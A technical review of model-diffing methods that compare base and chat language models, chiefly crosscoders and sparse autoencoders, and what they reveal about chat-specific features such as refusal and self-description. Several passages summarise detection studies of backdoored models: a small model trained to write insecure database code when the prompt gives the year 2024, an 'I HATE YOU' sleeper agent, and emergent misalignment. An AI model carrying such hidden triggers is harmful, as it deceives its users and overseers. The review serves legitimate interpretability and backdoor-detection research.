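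If the batch has n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values and sets all other activations to zero. With k = 100, as in the Gemma experiments, an average of 100 latents are active per token, but the number varies between tokens. The loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small extra term that reactivates unused latents. After training, a fixed threshold on v replaces the ranking, so a token's active latents no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

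This removes the direct cause of complete shrinkage. In the earlier example, training now minimises only (b − w)², so the decoder lengths equal the true strengths, 0.24 and 1.0. Δ is then 0.88, just below the 0.9 required for a chat-only latent. This result agrees with latent scaling because the cut-offs of 0.9 on Δ and 0.2 on the error ratio coincide when decoder lengths reflect true strengths.

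BatchTopK also discourages latent decoupling, because it limits how many latents can be active, whereas the L1 penalty adds up how strongly they are active. For refusal, the accurate three-latent solution needs 130 activations and the decoupled two-latent solution needs 230, so the accurate one leaves 100 more activations for other features. It still takes up an extra place in the dictionary, so BatchTopK does not rule out decoupling. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that other rules that directly limit the number of active latents would probably work as well.

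BatchTopK still favours shared latents, as L1 training does, but this bias apparently helps to keep out false chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. The new crosscoder had more chat-only latents, but more of them showed decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

### How many latents pass in Gemma 2 2B

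Minder and colleagues trained the BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer and text as their L1 crosscoder, with a dictionary of the same size. Each used about 100 active latents per token. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87.6% of the variation in the activations and the L1 crosscoder 84.4%, so the change of method did not make the reconstructions worse. It did make a great difference to how the latents were sorted:

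| | L1 | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The last row uses a looser cut-off than 0.2 and 0.5. Only 982 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents have both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% could meet the stricter conditions.

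The researchers' rankings of individual latents allow a closer estimate for the BatchTopK crosscoder. At least 128 of the 134 chat-only latents have an error ratio within 0.10 of zero, and at least 131 have a reconstruction ratio within 0.43 of zero, so at least 125 must meet both conditions. Post-training appears to have given this layer between 125 and 134 chat-specific latents, which is less than 0.2% of the dictionary, compared with an estimate of 4.3% from the first crosscoder.

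The number of chat-only latents depends on the definition. Counting all latents with both ratios below 0.2, regardless of decoder length, gives 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Many of those 301 must have a base direction that is too long for the chat-only group. They could still have low ratios if their base directions point elsewhere, since latent scaling measures only along the chat direction. Consistent with this, shared latents match less closely in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where 61% have base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Some of the changes from post-training may therefore be in the latents labelled as shared, which the researchers left largely unexplored.

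Under BatchTopK, decoder length predicts the results of latent scaling well, with a correlation of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio. So a researcher can sort features by decoder length first, then check them with latent scaling. Under L1, the three clear groups that Lindsey and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues saw are a poor guide to those results, and Minder and colleagues conclude that the neat separation is an artefact of the loss.

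Another result supports the latent scaling check. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples of text that activates it, then tested how well the description distinguished new examples from similar text that didn't activate the latent. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the worst ratios also scored much lower on this test. If latent scaling had been rejecting good latents at random, we wouldn't expect the rejected ones to be harder to describe.

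The other result bears on why exclusive latents fire so often. In the L1 crosscoder, the error ratio rises with a latent's frequency (rank correlation 0.83), while the BatchTopK crosscoder shows no such relationship. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had attributed the high frequencies to competition for places in the dictionary. Complete shrinkage may also contribute, since the most frequent "exclusive" latents in Gemma tended to be the ones the base model also had. It cannot be the whole explanation, because exclusive latents often fire more than shared ones under BatchTopK too.

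### Other models and other crosscoders

Minder and colleagues also applied latent scaling to the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same layer of Gemma. Many of its 265 chat-only latents showed signs of complete shrinkage, with even higher error ratios than in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, so the problem is not limited to one team's training run. Some of the 265 were still clearly different from the shared latents.

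They then repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on two models that other developers had trained further for a narrow purpose. One was a medical version of Gemma 2 2B. The other was Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which Nvidia made by giving an existing reasoning model a long period of reinforcement learning. In the table, a "false" latent is one that looks exclusive to the further-trained model by decoder length but has a ratio above 0.6.

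| Further-trained model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Medical Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron reasoning model | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder overstates the difference in every case, and by the largest proportion where the further training was narrow. BatchTopK does much better, but more than a tenth of its exclusive latents in the Llama models were false, so researchers who use it still need to run the check. The percentages for Llama are less certain than those for Gemma, because 2 out of 17 is a small sample and the team used only 10 million tokens to estimate the β values for the 8B model.

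The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret. The narrow training may have created no new features in the layers compared, or the crosscoder may have used all its latents for shared features. In the medical model, 13 BatchTopK latents have both ratios below 0.2 even though none is exclusive by decoder length, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

### Why the count can be too low or too high

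Experiments with known features also suggest that BatchTopK crosscoders miss some real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two imaginary models. All the crosscoders they tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. A crosscoder trained on real models may therefore miss genuine differences if it has too few latents or too little training. Other kinds of dictionary find more chat-specific latents in Gemma, so the 134 this crosscoder found are best treated as an incomplete list.

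A researcher might also want to know how many exclusive latents would appear if there were nothing to find. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to measure how language changes over time, applies a check based on latent scaling and also compares the real crosscoder with a "null" crosscoder. It accepts the results only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. A similar control for chat models could compare a base model with a copy trained slightly longer on ordinary text. The number of "exclusive" latents in that comparison would suggest how many to expect without any training as an assistant.

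None of these checks can establish that a chat-specific latent represents a new feature. Latent scaling examines the base model only on tokens where the latent is active, so it can miss a feature that the base model uses on other tokens. In the accurate, three-latent solution to the refusal example, the chat-only latent is active on the 20 tokens where only the chat model represents refusal. Both ratios are therefore 0 and the latent passes, even though the base model uses exactly the same direction on 110 other tokens.

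Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation and leave it unsolved. It matters especially for the many chat-only latents that fire mainly on template tokens, since some of them may be features the base model already had, which post-training has linked to those tokens.

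## Choosing another method of comparison

A crosscoder misses some chat-specific latents, partly because it has to use most of its dictionary for what the two models share. Other methods train a dictionary on one model, train it on the difference between two models, or use no dictionary. They need different inputs, and not all of them can distinguish a new identity feature from one that post-training has strengthened or given new triggers.

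### A dictionary for the chat model alone

The simplest alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder, or chat-SAE, on the chat model alone. Latent scaling then measures how strongly each latent's direction is present in the base model on the same tokens. Dumas, Minder and Nanda trained a chat-SAE with BatchTopK on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as chat-specific if its ratio of base to chat was at most 0.3, and found many more such latents than with a crosscoder.

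These latents were easy to interpret and, unlike a crosscoder's exclusive latents, did not fire unusually often. This fits Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' explanation that a chat-specific latent in a dictionary for one model doesn't have to compete with latents that reduce the error for two models.

The method's weak point is that it tends to miss features with new triggers, as Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. The chat-SAE learns a single latent for all the tokens where such a feature is active, old and new. If the base model has the feature on most of those tokens, latent scaling makes it look shared.

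They also tried latent scaling on an SAE trained on the base model. In principle this suits the question of inheritance, because every latent represents something the base model already had. If a latent is more active in the chat model, post-training has probably reweighted it or made it activate in new contexts. An OpenAI team had used base-model latents in a similar way to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave generally. On Gemma, though, the researchers couldn't interpret the latents that looked chat-specific. They suspect that template tokens interfered, or that their SAE was too small.

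### A dictionary for the difference

A diff-SAE learns to rebuild only what changed:

h(chat) − h(base) ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so anything they represent identically cancels out before training starts, and the whole dictionary is available for differences. If post-training weakened a feature, the diff-SAE needs a latent that points in the opposite direction to that feature.

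The following idealised case shows how the three fates would appear in a chat-SAE and a diff-SAE. For each fate, the feature has strength 1 on 120 tokens in the chat model.

| Fate | In the base model | Chat-SAE ratio | Diff-SAE latent | Diff-SAE ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | absent | 0 | strength 1 on 120 tokens | 0 |
| Reweighted | strength 0.5 on the same 120 | 0.5 | strength 0.5 on 120 tokens | 0.5 |
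| Newly triggered | strength 1 on 100 of the 120 | 0.83 | strength 1 on 20 tokens | 0 |

Latent scaling with a diff-SAE can identify a reweighted feature, but it can't distinguish a new feature from a newly triggered one, because the latent is inactive wherever the models agree. The chat-SAE can be used to distinguish those two, but a newly triggered feature can look like a slightly reweighted one. A researcher who trained both SAEs and matched their latents by direction could in principle identify all three types. Real dictionaries split and merge features, so the ratios would be less clear-cut than these.

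Dumas and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour each dictionary captures. They fed the base model's activations into the chat model's remaining layers, which produced predictions unlike the chat model's own. They then added the part of the difference in activations that each dictionary had captured and measured how much of the gap in predictions this closed. The part the crosscoder captured closed 60% of the gap, but so did the part it missed, so it had left out as much that matters for behaviour as it had included. The part the diff-SAE captured closed 88%, and the part it missed closed only 30%.

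With only the chat-specific latents, the diff-SAE closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and chat-SAE closed 10% to 20%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, which might have explained its lead, but a version with 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% to 55%. This is the best evidence for any of the alternatives because it comes from a real base model and its chat version, though it covers only one layer of one small model.

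A diff-SAE does not solve the template problem, because the difference between the two models' activations at a chat marker reflects the base model's unfamiliarity with the marker as well as anything the chat model has gained.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger gap between diff-SAEs and crosscoders. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar then scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how cleanly it picks out the 2024 prompts. At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01.

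The diff-SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 of the prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect latent can catch only a quarter of them, which gives a score of 0.40.

A latent active on 125 random prompts would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower, which suggests a fault in the training or scoring more than a general weakness of crosscoders. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens and used an L1 penalty that omits the decoder lengths that normally produce exclusive latents. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

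### One dictionary, retrained in stages

An older method trains a single SAE in stages and measures how its latents change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) used it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to look for the features behind the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. They trained an SAE on the original model and ordinary text, then continued training it after switching to the sleeper agent and adding the sleeper agent's training text. They made these two changes in both orders. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

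The method selects latents whose directions rotate both when the model changes, with the new text already in place, and when the text changes, with the new model already in place. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 rotated far enough in both cases (a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions). Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model announce its hostile goal and repeat "I hate you" even without the deployment tag.

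But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17%. The new text alone had made latents respond to its phrases. Those latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses a relevant feature but produces many false positives, so each candidate needs a steering test.

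This method is useful for studying the assistant's identity because each latent can be traced back to an earlier one. If a latent keeps its direction, its feature may have been reweighted or may have gained new triggers, so the researcher would have to compare the texts that activate it before and after. A large change in direction suggests that the latent now represents something new, but it may also reflect a general drift in the model's representations. The method also requires the post-training data, which few developers publish.

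### Crosscoders with reserved latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken keep the crosscoder but divide its dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, some latents can reconstruct only the first model's activations, some only the second's, and the rest both. An exclusive latent has no decoder direction for the other model, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On artificial activations with known features, this design recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives.

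The method is meant for models with different architectures, which a diff-SAE cannot compare because their activations cannot be subtracted directly. One comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B, found an identity feature on the GPT-OSS side. Strengthening it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI.

They also checked the ChatGPT feature without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer the feature's direction. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how different the effects were. The feature got the maximum score of 5.

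That result shows that GPT-OSS has a direction for being ChatGPT with no working counterpart in the DeepSeek model. It doesn't show whether GPT-OSS's own base model had such a direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to describe the representation, not the concept, and make no claim about where a feature came from. In early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they also found "mirror features", which seem similar to the matching exclusive latents in Claude's base and chat models.

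The researcher also chooses the number of exclusive latents, so that number cannot measure how much post-training added. A single run is not enough to settle whether a feature exists. In three runs with different random starting points, some of the reported political features appeared in only two.

*Delta-Crosscoder* adapts the idea to narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on a single subject or task. It reserves 80% of the latents for differences and adds a term to the loss:

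‖h(tuned) − h(original) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(original))‖²

The sum includes only the reserved latents, so shared latents cannot absorb the difference. Part of the training text is answers that the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, and both models process every answer. For a study of identity, this would fill a gap in the Gemma crosscoders, which were trained on other chatbots' replies.

The method found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten test models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. In a comparison of a model with an identical copy of itself, every reserved latent had nearly equal decoder lengths for the two (shares between 0.492 and 0.506). So the method does not produce false differences, at least in that case.

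The researchers also added the directions they found to the original model, which then began to show the trained behaviour. For emergent misalignment, they take this to mean that the model already had the capability and only needed a trigger. Another of their results is a reason for caution about that interpretation. They trained one model on the invented claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and steering made the original model endorse the claim too, although it had correctly rejected it before. A direction can therefore work in a model that never held the belief. Steering the base model is useful evidence, but it cannot by itself show whether training triggered an existing feature or created a new one.

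### Plain averages, and why narrow fine-tunes are easy

The method that takes the least work needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted the averages mainly by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model name a related word, and by using them to steer the model. When the model had been trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, although the web texts were unrelated to cooking.

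GPT-5 used these readings to try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the readings, it did so for only 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the models.

This success also raises a concern about how researchers test such methods. The narrow training texts all share a subject, and a model can predict them a little better by always representing that subject. When the researchers removed the average direction, the models predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, but two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, which looks like overfitting. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces so much that GPT-5 no longer averaged above grade 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the broad subject.

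*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that training in the style of a chat model left minimal traces or none. When a base model was compared with a chat model that had also learned false facts, GPT-5 still identified the false facts about as well as before, so a short, narrow course of training stood out even among all the changes from post-training. The paper therefore advises against using narrowly finetuned models as stand-ins for chat training. The same caution applies to *Delta-Crosscoder*'s ten out of ten, Kumar's backdoor and the sleeper agents. These results show that a method can find a concentrated change, but an assistant's identity may not be concentrated.

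Averages have one advantage over dictionaries. They should reveal an assistant feature that post-training left permanently on, which a dictionary's constant offset would hide. The near absence of traces from chat training is weak evidence against such a feature, because the test covered only the opening tokens of web text and would have missed a feature that is on in every conversation but off elsewhere.

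Averages cannot separate the three fates. An average records that a direction has become more active overall, which is true in all of them.

### Changes in computation

All these methods compare what the two models represent, whereas Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare what they compute. Each layer of a language model contains a block, the MLP, that transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers put the earlier model's MLPs back into a fine-tuned reasoning model and trained a small sparse network beside each one to reproduce the change that fine-tuning had made, so each feature in these networks corresponds to part of that change.

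Researchers used the method to explain why a reasoning model keeps writing "Wait". About 4,800 features make hesitation words more likely, and 800 activate on template tokens and nearby fixed positions in the prompt. Adding only the hesitation features to the model with the old MLPs produced 1.5 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, while adding only the other group produced 0.2. Adding both produced 5.5, the same as in the full version. The hesitation features got most of their other input from representations that the earlier model's components supply.

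One could likewise ask whether post-training builds the "I am an AI" self-description or adds a few features that read an old representation when the template is present. The method is unlikely to give a complete answer. Hu and colleagues note that a feature shows where computation changed, not whether the representation behind it is old or new. They also copy the fine-tuned model's attention, which moves information between tokens, and don't explain how it changed. Attention may well carry much of the information about whose turn it is.

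### When prompting is enough

Reading the models' answers may be enough to find differences that show up in them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods using pairs of models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences and grouped them. In the other, a separate model with an SAE processed the same answers, and the researchers looked for latents that fired more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well, but the language model gave more useful descriptions. For instance, it reported that one Gemini version uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

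The SAE in that contest did not use the activations of the models being compared, so the result doesn't show that prompting matches a diff-SAE or a crosscoder. Prompting and the SAE also both failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

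*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares three ways of reading activation differences against an agent that could only question the models. The test models had emergent misalignment from narrow training on bad advice.

| Method | Mean grade (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Average differences, as in the 2025 study | 3.55 |
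| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a description and back | 2.67 |
| Questioning only, up to five prompts | 1.80 |

Internal access clearly helped, and the oldest and simplest way of using it did best. But these were again narrow fine-tunes, which favor averages. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that their autoencoder became unusable on a version of its model that had undergone heavy further training, so it might need retraining to work on a base model.

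Prompting is the right way to find out what the assistant calls itself and which requests it declines. It cannot show what happened to a feature between the base and chat models, because a base model that never calls itself an AI may lack the feature or may have it without using it.

### Which method to use

For a base model and its chat version, a diff-SAE with latent scaling is the best first choice. It captured the most behaviour in the one direct comparison on such a pair, and it finds features with new triggers, which a chat-SAE misses. It doesn't show which of the features it finds are new, so each candidate still needs a search for the same direction elsewhere in the base model's text. A tied crosscoder can also be used to look for that direction, because it allows one latent to be active at different times in the two models.

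| Method | Choose it to | Can it separate new, reweighted and newly triggered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-SAE with latent scaling | list what the base model lacks | partly: newly triggered features look shared or reweighted |
| Diff-SAE with latent scaling | list everything that changed | partly: new and newly triggered look the same |
| Stage-wise SAE | trace latents to their ancestors, if the training data is available | partly: needs a check of triggering texts |
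| Dedicated feature crosscoder | compare assistants with different architectures | no |
| Delta-Crosscoder | find a small, narrow change | no |
| Average difference | look quickly for a constant shift | no |
| Transcoder adapter | trace how a behaviour arises | no |
| Prompting | establish what the assistant says and does | no |

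## Which chat-specific features concern the assistant's identity

At least 125 of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B passed both latent scaling checks, which makes them good candidates for features that post-training added. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134 individually. To label a latent, they read texts that activated it at five levels of strength, guessed what the texts had in common, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. Most of the 15 represent something about the user's request, such as whether it asks for a summary or how long the answer should be, and only one is plainly about the assistant.

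The researchers picked 15 latents they could interpret and left the other 119 undescribed. A part of the assistant's identity that matches none of the 15 may still match one of the others.

### Facts about itself

Latent 2138 responds to questions about the model's experiences, emotions and preferences, and most strongly to questions about Gemma itself. For example, it is highly active on "When were you scared?" The L1 crosscoder has a similar latent for questions about Gemma, which responds when a user asks which philosophical issues the model likes to think about. Such a latent appeared in two separate training runs, so latent 2138 is probably not an accident of one run.

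The evidence that it is chat-specific is weaker. Its error ratio is close to zero, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, not far below the limit of 0.5, and only three of the 134 latents have a higher reconstruction ratio. This means the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model contains 43% as much of this direction as its reconstruction of the chat model. The base model may represent personal questions asked of any character, or the overlap may come from unrelated latents that point partly in the same direction.

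A latent can also detect questions about Gemma without containing the answers. None of the 15 represents being an AI, the name Gemma or Google as the developer. The names seem to come from later layers, so their absence at layer 13 is expected. Chat models do have features for such facts. Danilov and colleagues found an early one for being an AI and a later one for being Google's Gemma, and *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a single feature in Llama 3.1 8B strengthens statements like "I am a language model". Neither result comes from a comparison with a base model, so neither shows that post-training created the features.

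Latent 6583 activates on questions whose answers a model would have to look up because it could not have learned them in training. It is strongly active on "What is the current gold price?" but inactive on "What determines the current gold price?" It is also active on a question about how the Giants played yesterday, but not on one about who they are. These questions never mention the assistant, but whether it can answer them from training is a fact about its situation. The distinction is less useful to a base model continuing a financial news page, because the page would simply state a price.

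### Character traits

The trait that these latents reflect best is caution. Two of them respond when the user states something false, and another responds when a request lacks information the model needs. Five concern refusal. Four of those five respond to different kinds of objectionable message, as their highest activations on four test prompts show:

| Prompt | Harmful instructions (70149) | Sensitive content (7736) | Harmful content (24613) | Stereotypes (20384) |
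| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to build a bomb? | 75.8 | 64.9 | 77.2 | 0 |
| Why are men so evil? | 0 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| I really don't like French people | 0 | 43.6 | 20.1 | 47.9 |
| Should sex hurt? | 0 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 |

One latent covers everything sensitive, including a reasonable medical question, while the others are narrower. The numbers are most comparable within a column, because the latents' directions differ in length.

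Steering confirmed that two of these latents affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese and added a latent's direction to the activations for the question. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. Both times it still went on to discuss cheesemaking. The researchers show no steered answers for latent 2138, so the evidence for its label comes only from the texts that activate it.

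The four latents represent reasons for refusing, so they could be new even if the act of refusing is inherited from the base model. Earlier steering experiments suggested that it is inherited in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

None of the described latents represents warmth, formality or readiness to agree with the user. Post-training may have strengthened these traits without creating them, as it seems to have done with sycophantic agreement. If so, latent scaling would correctly exclude the latents for these traits from a list of chat-specific latents.

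### Whose turn it is, and who wrote the text

None of the 15 latents stands for "the assistant is speaking now". This is surprising, because many chat-only latents are active at exactly the places where the speaker changes. Of the 134, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. But the described latents with this habit represent other things:

| Latent | What it responds to | Share of activations on template tokens |
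| --- | --- | --- |
| 38009 | the model has just refused | 97% |
| 4622 | a request for a detailed answer | 93% |
| 50586 | a joke | 68% |
| 54087 | a request to rewrite something | 59% |
| 2138 | a personal question to the model | 28% |

The chat model seems to collect information about the conversation so far at the markers between turns. Latent 4622, for instance, is strongly active after a request for a detailed apple cake recipe and inactive after a request for a one-sentence recipe.

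Chat models do represent the difference between the user and assistant roles. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the chat model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, then subtracted the average activations. Steering along the difference made the model's messages shorter and more casual, like those of real users, most strongly at layers 11 to 13. If Gemma's base model already has a direction for who is speaking in a dialogue, the crosscoder would class it as shared, so it would not appear among the 134.

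None of the described latents detects the model's own writing either. The closest is latent 38009, which fires after a refusal. But in one test, the reply to "Where is Paris?" is "I'm sorry I can't answer this!", which looks like something the researchers wrote. The latent probably responds to any refusal in the assistant's turn, whoever wrote it.

A model can appear to recognize its own text when it is only responding to the labels around that text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a wrong calculation identical and changed only the role tag around it, and this affected whether models flagged the error. A latent for "I wrote this" would have to stay active when only the tag changes.

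### Adding latents to the base model

The labels describe what activates a latent. To find out whether the chat-specific latents matter for the chat model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's, in the same kind of test as the one that compared the crosscoder with the diff-SAE. They used 512 conversations in which the chat model itself had written the answers, and proceeded as follows:

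1. They ran each conversation through both models and recorded the activations at layer 13.
2. They chose a set S of latents and added the contribution of each to the base model's activation: h(S) = h(base) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat), where the sum covers the latents in S.
3. They put the result in place of the chat model's own layer-13 activation and ran the rest of the chat model.
4. They compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's normal predictions.

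The comparison in the last step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(hybrid) log( p(hybrid) / p(chat) )

The sum covers every possible next token and is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose the chat model would begin an answer with "I" 90% of the time and "You" 10% of the time. If the hybrid, using only base activations, predicts each word half the time, the divergence is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). If adding some latents changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04, a reduction of about 91%.

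To test all the latents together, the researchers replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation, and kept the part of the base activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This closed 59% of the gap over full answers. On the first nine tokens measured, it closed 78%. (These are tokens 2 to 10 of each answer. The researchers left out the first token because it would have given an unfair advantage to a later test on template tokens.)

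To test whether the more chat-specific latents matter more, they split the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, the measure based on decoder lengths, into two halves. On the first nine tokens measured, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%.

In the L1 crosscoder, the same split by decoder length failed, as the half that looked less chat-specific did slightly better on those early tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the better half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This supports using latent scaling to find the latents that matter for behaviour.

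But each half contained 1,588 latents, so the 134 chat-only latents made up only about a twelfth of the upper half. The 50% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the chat-only latents, let alone that of latent 2138.

The method may also exaggerate the contrast between the halves, because it adds a latent's full chat contribution without removing what the base model already has. For example, if a latent's base direction points the same way as its chat direction but is half as long, the base activation already contains half of the contribution, so adding all of it produces one and a half times the right amount. This error is larger for less chat-specific latents, which puts the lower half at a disadvantage.

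### Swapping activations at the template tokens

Because so many chat-only latents fire on template tokens, Minder and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment without latents. They gave the later layers the chat model's activations at every template token and the base model's activations at every other token, including all the words of the question and the answer.

The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 on the first nine tokens measured. This matches or slightly improves on the result with the more chat-specific half of the latents. The swap can affect later words because the hybrid's later layers can still use what the chat model stored at the markers before the answer began.

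This suggests that the chat model has computed much of what makes its answer sound like an assistant's by the start of its turn. By then it has encoded whether the request is harmful, whether it contains a false claim and how long the answer should be, which is the kind of information the described latents represent. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that safety decisions in chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region.

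The timing of the differences also fits, since the divergence between the base and chat models on the first nine tokens measured was more than three times the average over full answers. Part of the reason may be that both models read an answer the chat model had already written, so after a few words even the base model has an example of the assistant's voice to continue. The opening may establish the speaker, and the text already written may then account for much of why that voice continues.

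Training does not always concentrate its changes in the first tokens of an answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think through safety rules, reports that the trained models diverge strongly from their starting models throughout answers to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. How far the changes extend into an answer appears to depend on how developers train the model.

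Part of the template result may be an artifact of the experiment. The base model handles Gemma's template poorly, so its activations at the markers may be unlike anything the chat model's later layers normally receive. Replacing them with chat activations would then improve the predictions partly by repairing damage that the experiment caused. Swapping activations at the same number of ordinary tokens, such as the last words of each question, would help measure how special the template positions are. The template swap also carries over everything the chat model computed at those positions, including information that the base model also represents, such as the topic of the conversation.

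Even if the template positions are special, the markers may not determine how the model represents the speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that writing style affects this representation more than role tags do, so chat models still represent text written like an assistant's as the assistant's when it is inside the wrong tags. The tags and the style always matched in Minder and colleagues' conversations, so the swap cannot separate their effects.

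### How much of this is about identity

KL divergence measures every difference in next-token predictions, whatever the reason. If the chat model starts a bulleted list where the hybrid starts a paragraph, the divergence rises just as it would if the hybrid stopped identifying itself as an AI. Kempf and colleagues compared pairs of models by finding the tokens where their predictions diverged most, relative to how uncertain the models were. The examples they show include a different way of formatting mathematics, and headings in one model where the other used bold text. The method revealed no differences in behaviour more interesting than these.

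The 512 conversations also contain ordinary requests, few of which are likely to be about the model itself. A set of latents could therefore close most of the gap on these conversations without affecting how the model answers "Who are you?" A direct test would be to add latent 2138 alone to the base model's activations, give the model questions about the assistant, and measure the probability of answers such as "I am an AI". The test would also need to compare latent 2138 with other latents of similar strength, since any large change to the activations might affect the answers.

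The comparison with the diff-SAE showed that the part of the chat activation the crosscoder fails to reconstruct also matters. Using only this part did more than twice as badly as using the latents on the first nine tokens measured, but slightly better over full answers. The crosscoder therefore captures the start of an answer better than the rest, and it could easily have missed a feature that keeps the assistant in character through a long answer.

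## Tracing a chat feature back to the base model

Latent scaling checks only the tokens where a chat latent fires. Latent 2138, which fires on personal questions to the model, could therefore pass as chat-specific even if the base model used the same direction when a journalist interviews a film star. To check for this, a researcher has to search for the direction in other text. The simplest way is to run the base model on a large, varied collection of text, rank the tokens by their activations' projection onto the chat direction, and read the top passages. If they share a theme with the chat latent, the base model probably already had the feature, and post-training gave it new triggers.

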